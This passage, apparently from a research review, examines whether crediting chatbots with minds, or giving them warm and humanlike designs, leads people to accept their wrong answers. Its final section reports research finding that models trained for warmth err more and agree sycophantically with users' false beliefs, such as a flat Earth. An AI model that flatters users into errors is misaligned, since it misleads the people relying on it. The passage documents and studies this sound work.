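Such talk is not irrational. A driver can say that her navigation system wants her to turn left without believing that it has feelings. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that a good way to predict what ChatGPT will say is to treat it as a helpful and honest assistant with suitable beliefs and goals. In practice, users can't calculate the next word from the model's weights. People may therefore describe chatbots in mental terms because it is useful, and their wording is poor evidence of how they would answer if a researcher asked them directly whether the chatbot wants anything.

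People can also trust a chatbot that they picture as nothing like a mind. One of Shi and colleagues' participants, who rated their own knowledge of AI at 2 out of 5, dismissed the idea that a reply might be biased, calling it "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation". This person trusted the chatbot because they didn't think it could have a motive to mislead them. People who picture a chatbot as a database may feel the same way, but the national poll did not test whether they accepted wrong answers.

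Blame is similarly ambiguous. In one scenario, a chatbot supplied academic references that it might have fabricated, and 13 of the 34 participants held the model itself responsible, while 11 blamed the company. Those who blamed the model may have been judging it as an agent, but they gave reasons such as that it "might have bias", and one might blame a faulty thermometer in the same way.

Stone's study tested the connection between the two kinds of belief in an experiment. Participants read a news story that described language models either in humanlike terms or with computational metaphors. The wording made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to the models. One news story is a weak intervention, and people who already use ChatGPT may have settled opinions about it. But if learning that a chatbot computes were enough to remove the impression that it thinks, the two groups'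 ratings should have differed at least a little.

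## Do people who credit chatbots with more mind accept more of their answers?

Most surveys of beliefs about chatbots don't measure behavior, and most experiments on reliance don't measure whether participants think the chatbot has a mind. Two recent studies measured both. In each, people who credited a chatbot with more intelligence followed its advice somewhat more often, but people who credited it with more consciousness or feeling did not.

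### A quiz with advice from "ChatGPT"

In July and August 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger population, such as Colombia or Germany. After answering each one, participants saw which country ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It consisted only of a country's name, with no explanation or friendly tone that might sway someone.

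About half the participants rated ChatGPT's mind before the quiz, and the rest rated it afterward. They rated from 1 to 100 whether it had conscious experiences, then how capable it was of each of 20 mental states. Ten of the states, including knowing, memory, reasoning and planning, measured attributed intelligence. The other ten, including happiness, fear and guilt, measured attributed experience. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Consciousness got the lowest possible rating from 43% of participants.

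The advice contradicted participants' first answers on 39% of the questions, or about 15 of the 40, and participants switched their answers in 58.3% of those cases. The main planned test was whether people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious switched more often. They switched slightly less often. The correlation was −0.10, so consciousness ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in switching.

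The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their results were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. This is strong evidence, at least in this quiz, against the common worry that people who see a chatbot as more conscious accept more of its answers. But the results were only about twice as probable under no correlation as under a correlation in either direction, so the true relationship could be zero or slightly negative. The researchers kept recruiting participants to try to settle this, and stopped at their planned limit of 500, 90 of whom they excluded.

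The results were clearer for the 20 mental states. In a regression that included ratings of both intelligence and experience, switching rose with attributed intelligence (B = 0.31) and fell with attributed experience (B = −1.04). People who gave high consciousness ratings tended to rate both intelligence and experience higher, so the two relationships may have partly cancelled out in the consciousness result. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, but may suspect an emotional AI of being volatile or biased. They did not test that explanation, and they note that feelings might count for more when someone wants relationship advice than when someone asks about the population of Germany.

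### How large is the difference?

The coefficient of 0.31 means that for each extra point of attributed intelligence, on the 100-point scale, people switched 0.31 percentage points more often when the advice conflicted with their answer. Attributed intelligence had a standard deviation of 25, so a person one standard deviation above another switched about 8 percentage points more often, or a little more than one extra switch over 15 conflicts.

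The evidence that this relationship exists is strong, but attributed intelligence explains only a small part of the variation in how often people switched. In each half of the quiz, the switching rate had a standard deviation of at least 37 points, so many participants must have switched almost always or almost never. Colombatto and colleagues describe the relationship as strong, but the difference is modest compared with that variation.

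Multiplying the experience coefficient, −1.04, by the standard deviation gives a misleading figure of 20 points less switching, which does not fit the researchers' description of the relationship as weak. The probable reason is that the regression also included an interaction between the two ratings, so each coefficient describes people whose other rating was near zero. Many people rated ChatGPT's feelings near zero, so the intelligence coefficient, 0.31, describes a common kind of user. The experience coefficient describes a rare kind, since few people would deny ChatGPT all intelligence and still credit it with rich feelings. The interaction was small and not statistically significant, but taken at face value it makes the experience slope about half as steep for someone with an average intelligence rating.

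The closest thing to a replication is in the appendix of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which extends the 2025 study of short videos about language models. In August 2025, the researchers gave eight two-choice questions to 604 US adults who used chatbots at most once or twice a week. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. For each question, participants read a response of about 100 words from a fictitious language model named Theta, then gave their own answer. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the responses, including both right and wrong ones, contradicted themselves.

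Participants rated language models' mental capacities on ten seven-point scales. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that people who gave higher average ratings for cognitive capacities, such as knowing, remembering and reasoning, agreed with Theta more often (β = 0.163). Ratings for emotional capacities did not significantly predict agreement.

This coefficient is in log-odds, so its size in percentage points depends on the starting level. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. Rating language models one point higher on cognitive capacity multiplies those odds by about 1.18, giving 3.5 to 1, or 78%. The difference is about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 5. Across the eight questions, four people who each rated language models one point higher would together produce about one extra agreement.

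The label "emotional" came from a factor analysis of 40 capacities in an earlier experiment, but the five that Chen and colleagues kept for this one were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, none of which is a feeling. Their result therefore supports the finding that people who credit a chatbot with consciousness do not follow it more, but it provides little evidence about those who credit it with joy, fear or pain.

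Still, the two studies found the same pattern for intelligence despite many differences. One used a bare answer attributed to the best-known chatbot, and the other used a paragraph of argument from an unknown system. The pattern is therefore unlikely to depend on the details of either study, although Chen and colleagues had not planned their analysis in detail beforehand, and it needs to be replicated.

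### Did people accept more wrong answers?

Neither study reported whether people who credited the chatbot with more intelligence accepted more of its wrong answers in particular. Colombatto and colleagues counted switches toward right and wrong advice together. Chen and colleagues allowed the baseline level of agreement to differ between right and wrong answers but estimated a single slope for both.

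In the population quiz, following the advice left participants' average accuracy almost unchanged. Their first answers were right 62.7% of the time and their final answers 63.1%. The advice was right 62.5% of the time. Each question had only two options, so when the advice disagreed with a participant's first answer, exactly one of the two answers was right, and it was the advice in about half of those cases.

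These averages are enough to estimate how well people chose when to switch. The advice contradicted a wrong answer on about 19 of every 100 questions and a right answer on about another 19. The published switching rate and final accuracy together imply that participants switched on roughly 60% of the conflicts where the advice was right and 57% of those where it was wrong. That is a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.07, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad.

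If so, the extra switches by people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were probably split about evenly between right and wrong advice. Someone who credited it with one standard deviation more intelligence than another person did would have accepted about 0.6 more wrong answers and about 0.6 more right ones over the whole quiz. That is more overreliance by the usual definition, even though the person's score would be unchanged. The estimate assumes that these people were no better or worse than others at spotting ChatGPT's errors, and the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

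People judge advice better when they have evidence of their own. In an experiment from *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants judged what they saw on a screen, received advice from another person or a computer algorithm, and could then revise their choice. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, they switched only 29.5% of the time, and considerably more often when that answer had been wrong. Most people have no such evidence when asked which of two distant countries is more populous.

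Theta's questions were harder still, because the intuitive answer was often wrong. Participants agreed with Theta 79.7% of the time when it was wrong and 70.7% when it was right, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. They were also more confident and spent less time on the question when Theta was wrong. Participants did not answer before reading Theta's response, so they may sometimes have agreed only because of what they already believed, such as that food takes 30 seconds to reach the stomach.

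Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did separate right answers from wrong ones, though they asked about trust rather than beliefs about chatbots' minds. They gave 199 people six difficult questions with four options each. A chatbot's answer appeared automatically, and it was wrong on half of the questions each person saw. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot gave some participants the correct answer, the Champawat tigress, and gave others a wrong one, the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could search the web or consult another chatbot.

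Each figure in the table is the factor by which the odds of agreeing with the chatbot changed when a person scored one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Odds of agreeing with a wrong answer | Odds of agreeing with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| General trust in chatbots as a source of information | × 2.0 | × 1.7 |
| Judging the question difficult for the chatbot | × 0.15 | × 0.21 |
| Familiarity with the topic | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
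| Confidence in one's own answer | × 0.75 | × 1.1 (not significant) |

People with higher trust accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, by similar amounts. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting an answer would, if their trust were one standard deviation higher, have about a 67% chance of accepting it if it was wrong and a 63% chance if it was right. In signal detection terms, trust mainly went with a lower criterion, meaning a greater willingness to accept answers whether or not they were right. Trust helped accuracy when the chatbot was right and hurt it when the chatbot was wrong. It made no significant difference to accuracy overall, so total scores alone would not show these effects.

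The judgment that a question was too hard for the chatbot was a better predictor than general trust. This may be why broad ratings of intelligence predict so little. A user may think that ChatGPT is highly intelligent and still doubt that it knows about man-eating tigers. But Yazan and colleagues asked how difficult each question was for the chatbot only after participants had answered it. Someone who had searched the web and found a different answer might have concluded from that that the question was hard. The researchers also measured general trust after all six questions, so catching an error could have lowered it.

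The results support the idea that trusting people check less. A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened, and those with more trust were much less likely to visit an ordinary website. Most participants did the same thing every time, with 82 of the 199 opening such a site for every question and 63 never opening one. But opening more websites did not predict higher accuracy or less agreement with wrong answers, so less checking does not obviously explain why trusting people accepted more errors.

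### What people say about trust, and what they do

In the population quiz, people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to trust it more but not to accept more of its answers. Consciousness ratings rose with self-reported general trust in ChatGPT (r = 0.25), and people who reported more general trust switched more (r = 0.41). If consciousness ratings were related to switching only through general trust, the expected correlation between them would be 0.25 × 0.41, or about 0.10. The actual correlation was about −0.10.

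Stated trust was related to switching when the question was more specific. Participants' trust in ChatGPT's advice on the countries, which they reported at the end, had a correlation of 0.58 with switching but only 0.11 with consciousness ratings. Perhaps people who see ChatGPT as conscious trust it with other matters, such as personal problems, and said so when asked about its advice in general. Some people may also favor the high end of any rating scale, which would create a correlation between two ratings but not between a rating and a decision to switch.

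An older experiment also found that people can report more trust in an agent without adopting more of its advice. In *More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019), people worked toward a joint goal with an agent presented as a computer, a virtual character or a human. They reported more trust when the agent was more humanlike, but whether they adopted its advice depended only on how good the advice was. This is only indirect evidence on the question here, because the experiment varied the agent's presentation and did not measure beliefs about its mind.

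Most research on anthropomorphism and trust relies on self-reports, which is why it gives a more alarming impression than the two studies of behavior. *Talking body* describes two earlier meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. One covered 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found that anthropomorphism had a medium-sized positive effect on perceived trust. The other covered 108 samples, with about 11,000 people who dealt with robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, and also found a positive effect on trust.

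Individual studies of chatbots often get similar results. In *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, people who found a chatbot more humanlike reported more affective trust (r = 0.41), meaning trust based on feelings toward the chatbot. Participants saw chatbots with different degrees of humanlike design, so the correlation reflects both the design and differences between people. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, a meta-analysis of 800 effect sizes from experiments with text chatbots, also tests features that researchers varied rather than beliefs that users already held.

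*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption, found that anthropomorphism influenced trust more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and that the relationship was weaker in more individualistic cultures. The two studies that recorded both beliefs and behavior recruited Americans, so their small effects may not hold in the countries where people see chatbots as most humanlike.

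Pooling studies cannot correct for inconsistent measurement. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles and found that researchers defined and measured trust inconsistently. *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI* reports the same problem with measures of anthropomorphism. One study might record whether a voice sounds human and another whether people think the system has intentions, and averaging their results would not give an estimate for either.

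How humanlike a chatbot seems may also be the wrong quality to measure. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people, mostly students, talk with chatbots instructed to show different levels of warmth and competence. Going from the lowest to the highest warmth made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more humanlike on a seven-point scale, but raised self-reported trust by only 0.6 points. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no significant effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed. People can therefore trust a chatbot more because it seems capable, without finding it more humanlike. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes an experiment that fits this account. Presenting a system as humanlike influenced whether people accepted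 its advice only when the researchers controlled for perceived competence.

### Do people follow a human more than an AI?

If crediting an adviser with a mind made its advice more persuasive, people should follow a human more readily than an AI that gives the same advice, because almost everyone thinks other people have minds. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people credited artificial agents with less agency and competence than humans but trusted them about as much.

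In one of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI advisers. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them in writing with "an advisor", who was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers assigned each adviser an answer to argue for, right or wrong. GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, even though 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 identified it as an AI.

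That comparison is weak because GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long and probably argued better. The participants who talked to a human provide a cleaner comparison, since 53% of them thought they had been talking to an AI. On the final question, human advisers persuaded 51% of one group and 47% of the other, a difference well within chance. Believing that the messages came from a machine rather than a person made little difference to whether people were persuaded.

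This evidence is indirect, because Jones and colleagues asked participants about the adviser's identity, not its mental capacities. They also asked after the discussions, so the adviser's persuasiveness could have influenced participants' guesses. But the result agrees with the population quiz. People who thought the adviser was human presumably credited it with feelings and consciousness, yet its advice did not persuade them noticeably more.

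### Why might attributed intelligence go with agreement?

People who rate a chatbot as more intelligent may follow it more for reasons other than that belief. A generally favorable attitude toward AI might lead people both to rate a chatbot as intelligent and to take its advice. A habit of saying yes could have the same effect, since participants in the population quiz pressed "y" to switch. Neither works well as a complete explanation, because both should also have made people who gave high ratings for feelings switch more, and those people switched less.

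Lack of knowledge about the subject could also explain both the belief and the switching, and it is harder to rule out. Colombatto and colleagues did not adjust for participants' own accuracy in the regression linking attributed intelligence to switching. In the video study, people whose mistaken ideas happened to match Theta's may have agreed with it more and thought better of language models as a result.

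In the population quiz, people who often used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa took more of the advice. A difference of one standard deviation in use was associated with about 7 percentage points more switching, almost as much as the same difference in attributed intelligence. People who are used to asking a device for facts may accept what it tells them. Those who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious but took less of its advice. How often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT made no significant difference.

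Using a chatbot could also change how much mind people credit it with. Colombatto and colleagues checked for this by comparing people who rated ChatGPT before the quiz with those who rated it afterward, and found no significant difference in how much intelligence they attributed to it. Chen and colleagues found that answering questions with Theta's help lowered cognitive ratings in two of their four groups, by about half a point. Theta contradicted itself in half of its responses, so participants had reason to think less of it. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, a video presenting language models as companions raised people's ratings without raising their overall agreement with Theta, which is a reason to doubt that the belief has much effect.

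Even if the belief affects whether people accept a chatbot's answers, the effect may have little to do with minds. Rating whether ChatGPT is good at "knowing" and "memory" is close to rating whether it gets facts right, and a person could rate an encyclopedia highly for the same reason. To separate attributed intelligence from expected accuracy, researchers would need to ask people how accurate they expect the chatbot to be on the task, then test whether attributed intelligence still predicts acceptance among people with the same expectation.

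A better test would also need advice that is harmful to follow. Participants in the population quiz were never told whether the advice was right, so anyone who overestimated ChatGPT's intelligence got no feedback to correct them. Participants' behavior also gives no sign that they worked out for themselves whether the advice was right. They switched on 57% of conflicts in the first half and 60% in the second, and those who happened to receive more accurate advice did not follow it significantly more.

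In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants talked to an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. For the last discussion, the researchers chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who gave in replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, 48% gave in, compared with 21% of those who had seen the correct answer after each earlier discussion. Researchers could repeat this experiment and have participants rate the assistant's intelligence and feelings before the first discussion. The results could show whether people who credit the assistant with more of a mind give up more correct answers, and whether they take longer to stop trusting it when it keeps misleading them.

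## Does making a chatbot more humanlike make people accept more errors?

People who think a chatbot is more intelligent follow its advice slightly more often, but this correlation doesn't establish that the belief is the cause. Experiments that randomly assign people to a more humanlike or a plainer chatbot can show how the design itself affects them.

Only two of these experiments measured how many wrong answers people accepted, and each had fewer than 200 participants. In the largest experiment, people chatted about everyday topics such as food and then played a game for money. In others, people rated the chatbot or its answers.

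### Four versions of one chatbot

In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and told them they would be talking to a language model. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers separately varied how humanlike its design was and how sociable it was, which gave four versions. In the more humanlike design, it had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the plainer design, it had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent delivery. To vary sociability, the researchers instructed it either to be warm and empathetic, ask social follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style, or to keep to facts and the task.

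On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the version with both sets of humanlike features 0.386 points higher than the version with neither. Each set alone produced about half of that increase. Ratings for feelings, personality and empathy also rose, but ratings for intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

After the chat, participants played a trust game, which economists use to measure trust between people. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to give the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to give back. People who had talked to the most humanlike version gave it almost exactly as many points as people who had talked to the least humanlike one (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). An equivalence test ruled out differences of 0.20 standard deviations or more. Self-reported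 trust did not rise significantly either.

The trust game, however, shows whether people expect another player to share, not whether they believe what a chatbot tells them. Someone who hands over 40 points turns them into 120, and comes out ahead only if the AI returns more than 40. The researchers also told participants that the AI was trying to maximize its own points. Anyone who took that literally should have handed over nothing, however good they thought the chatbot was at medicine or history. A person might also give half their points to a chatbot they like and still check everything it says about a drug.

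The change in design was also mild. All four versions ran on a model that is sociable by default, and the published figures imply that the most humanlike version raised perceived human-likeness by about a third of a standard deviation. In the population quiz, consciousness ratings correlated at 0.25 with self-reported trust. If perceived human-likeness caused trust to that extent, that increase would raise trust by only about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably even with 600 people per version.

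People given the humanlike design did write more, sending more messages than those given the plainest version (d = 0.25). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that longer messages from each side encouraged longer ones from the other. The sociable versions also asked follow-up questions, so some of the extra messages may have been answers. People who write more to a chatbot have more chances to be misled, but writing more does not in itself show that they believe it.

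The averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians who talked to humanlike versions trusted the chatbot more, were more inclined to use it again and more often saw it as a friend. In Japan, the name, emoji and informal style lowered all three when the chatbot lacked the extra warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly present these results as exploratory. They made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. At the usual threshold, about five would be significant by chance. Each version also had only about 100 people per country, too few to detect small effects. The results suggest that a feature people like in one country may put them off in another, but testing that would require more people in each country.

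### A voice, and the word "I"

A voice might do more than a name and an emoji to make a chatbot seem human. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the replies, and others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Each reply began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and was otherwise identical.

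The voice raised the system's human-likeness score by less than one point out of 25. People who heard it also rated the replies as more accurate, even though the words were the same. But they did not find the system significantly more trustworthy overall, and they were about as likely as the others to say they would check the answers elsewhere. The human-likeness score combined five ratings, including one for competence, so it is unclear whether the voice made the system seem more like a person, more capable, or both.

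*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two effects of voice among 1,530 US adults. Generation Z participants (aged 18 to 26) found the system less humanlike and less accurate than older participants did, but the effects of voice did not differ significantly between generations.

The word "I" made no overall difference in either analysis. In the 2024 results, it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. There is no obvious reason why it would have opposite effects on the two topics, so these results need to be replicated before anyone bases a chatbot's design on them.

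These experiments leave open whether a voice leads people to accept more errors. Participants rated the answers but did not have to make decisions or act on them, and the researchers did not compare right answers with wrong ones. The result for voice is still concerning because people thought better of the same information even though it was no more accurate.

### Warmth, competence and seeming to understand

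In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, warmth made a chatbot seem more humanlike, but competence raised self-reported trust far more than warmth did. Most of the effect of warmth came from raising it from minimal to medium, which added about 1.0 point to human-likeness and 0.5 points to trust on seven-point scales. Raising it further to maximal made no significant difference to either. If this holds more widely, making a chatbot friendlier will change how people see it mainly when it starts out unfriendly. That could be one reason why different versions of GPT-4o, none of them hostile, had such similar effects on trust.

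The large effect of competence on trust is partly reassuring. Kadambi and colleagues defined competence as capability and coherence, so the least competent chatbot probably gave visibly worse replies, and it was sensible to trust it less. But a fluent wrong answer lacks the visible flaws that would lead people to distrust it.

The other 57 of the study's 115 participants talked to chatbots that showed different levels of cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Raising either kind from its lowest level to its highest made the chatbot seem between 0.4 and 0.5 points more humanlike. For cognitive empathy, this change also raised trust by 0.5 points, but for affective empathy it did not raise trust significantly.

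Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what happens when a chatbot seems to understand the user. The result resembles that of the population quiz, where attributing intelligence was associated with taking more advice and attributing experience was not. However, cognitive empathy raised usefulness ratings by 0.9 points, more than it raised trust, so people may have trusted those chatbots because the replies suited their situation better. A chatbot can also write "I understand" without inferring anything about the user, and none of these experiments tested the effect of that phrase alone.

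Kadambi and colleagues conclude that personal topics, such as relationship advice, amplified the effects, but the evidence for this is weak. Each participant discussed only one of four topics, the topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no two topics differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### A friendly chatbot that is wrong

Yazan and colleagues did test whether people accept more errors from a friendlier chatbot. Each of their 199 participants used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one to answer all six questions. The researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers so that the facts and sources stayed the same. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. On average, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.7 out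 of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8, so even the neutral one seemed fairly friendly.

The table shows the warm style's effect as a regression coefficient in log-odds and as the factor by which it multiplied the odds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if warmth had no effect.

| Outcome | Coefficient | Odds with the warm chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 0.72 | × 2.1 | 0.030 |
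| Agreeing with a right answer | 0.66 | × 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Agreeing, all answers together | 0.47 | × 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | × 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Answering correctly, all questions together | 0.18 | × 1.2 | 0.23 |

The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a very small to an almost fourfold increase in the odds.

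The results of Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth made people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them, as general trust did in the same study. In signal detection terms, warmth lowered the criterion, and there is no sign that it reduced sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. The p-values for wrong and right answers do fall on opposite sides of 0.05, but the coefficients are nearly equal, and the difference between them is far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

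Accepting more wrong answers should lower a person's score when the chatbot is wrong. The estimate is in that direction but far from significant. This may be partly because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

The effect on wrong answers needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it is the only one of the five effects in the table that is statistically significant. The regressions also adjusted for participants' confidence, their familiarity with the topic and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, all of which they reported after answering. If the warm style changed any of those judgments, for example by making the question seem easier for the chatbot, adjusting for them distorts the estimate of the style's total effect, which could be too high or too low. Comparing how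 often people accepted wrong answers from the two chatbots, without these adjustments, would avoid this problem.

### Who checks

Yazan and colleagues found no evidence that warmth made people check less. Warmth made no significant difference to whether participants opened an ordinary website, consulted another AI tool or sent the chatbot a message. Participants checked largely out of habit. In their written comments, 33 described checking every answer, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, and 51 did not mention checking.

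People with more general trust in chatbots were less likely to consult other AI tools or ordinary websites. With each standard deviation increase in trust, the odds of consulting another AI tool were about 70% lower, and the odds of sending a message to the same chatbot were 2.7 times as high. So people with high trust who wanted to know more tended to go back to the chatbot whose answer was in question. One wrote that they use ChatGPT all day and "kind of blindly trust it".

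Participants who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools than they usually did. Careful people may simply consult more tools. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with chatbots and related terms did not check more, but each additional standard deviation of familiarity was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found.

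Only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them held it against the chatbot. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influences people subconsciously. It may, but participants would also have failed to mention warmth if it had not influenced them.

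### Faces and names on a panel of advisers

The other experiment that counted accepted errors found no clear effect. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people in Japan made 50 predictions from short profiles. Depending on their group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. After each first guess, participants read advice from three AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer.

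In the humanlike condition, the advisers had names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. Tsuchiya and Baba confirmed that people found these advisers' way of speaking more humanlike and had a stronger sense that the advisers had intentions, emotions or personality. The table shows how often participants abandoned a right answer because most of the advisers were wrong, which is the study's most direct measure of overreliance.

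| Prediction | Right answers abandoned, standard panel | Right answers abandoned, humanlike panel |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 62% | 57% |
| Reoffending | 32% | 26% |
| Dating | 42% | 44% |

None of these differences is significant, and in two of the three, people overrelied less on the humanlike panel. But each group had only about 30 people, so every difference has a margin of error of 15 to 20 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter. The comparison is also weaker than it looks because it sets new participants who saw the humanlike panel against participants from an earlier experiment who saw the standard one.

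The same kind of participants responded strongly to agreement among the advisers. In the income task with the standard panel, they gave up a right answer 79% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but only 40% when one of the three dissented. Unlike a face, agreement looks like evidence that an answer is correct. In the reoffending task, people who thought the AI was more intelligent than they were also switched answers more, with correlations of 0.43 for the standard panel and 0.48 for the humanlike one. The correlations in the other two tasks were smaller and not significant.

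### Competence, uncertainty or friendliness?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that humanlike design increases trust only when people also see the system as competent and as sharing their goals. This would explain why their design did not increase trust, since it left ratings of competence unchanged. The explanation would be stronger if another version had raised both perceived competence and trust, but none did. They measured trust with a game about sharing money, and we would also expect a null result if competence did not affect trust in that game.

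Kadambi and colleagues' results count against the idea that friendliness works only for a chatbot that people already think is capable, because warmth added about as much trust when the chatbot was incompetent as when it was competent. Friendliness could still work by making the chatbot seem more capable. Warmth raised ratings of usefulness by about half a point in that experiment, and a voice made identical answers seem more accurate. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure perceived competence before people decide whether to accept an answer, then see whether warmth still matters among people who gave the same rating.

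Yazan and colleagues favor uncertainty as the explanation. They argue that when the chatbot was wrong, its answer was more likely to conflict with what participants found elsewhere, and a friendly tone made participants more likely to accept it. If so, warmth should matter more for wrong answers than for right ones, but in their data it mattered about equally. Their questions were a poor test because they chose topics on which sources disagree, so participants could be unsure even when the chatbot was right. An experiment that mixed easy and hard questions could show whether warmth matters only for the hard ones.

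Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks also involved a lot of uncertainty, since participants' first guesses were right only 64% of the time, yet humanlike advisers made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that any humanlike feature will sway people who are unsure. But the evidence is weak because the groups were small, and names and photographs are different from praise and enthusiasm. The warm chatbot complimented users with phrases like "Amazing question!", so people may have gone along with it because they liked it, because they felt flattered, or because they took its enthusiasm for confidence.

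The data cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out that the effect of warmth on wrong answers was due to chance. They do show that people can find a chatbot more humanlike without trusting it more, so a general rule that humanlike design leads to overreliance is too simple.

These experiments also don't show whether attributing intelligence to a chatbot causes people to follow it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot's intelligence, but their design did not change the ratings, and they did not count how many errors participants accepted. Yazan and colleagues counted accepted errors but did not ask what participants thought about the chatbot's mind.

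### Warm models make more mistakes

Yazan and colleagues kept the content of the answers fixed so that warmth could affect only the user. Making a real chatbot friendlier may also change its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then compared each model with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

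On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The original models also showed sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken views, but the warm models did it more.

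In one example, a user who says they feel down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. In a less blatant example from the Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the study, someone asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models reject the myth, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

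Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth caused the errors. They trained three of the models on curt, emotionally neutral rewrites of the same replies, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Training alone therefore did not explain the errors. Nor did a general loss of ability, since four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge, and all five did in mathematics. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, sometimes had a similar effect, but it was smaller and less consistent.

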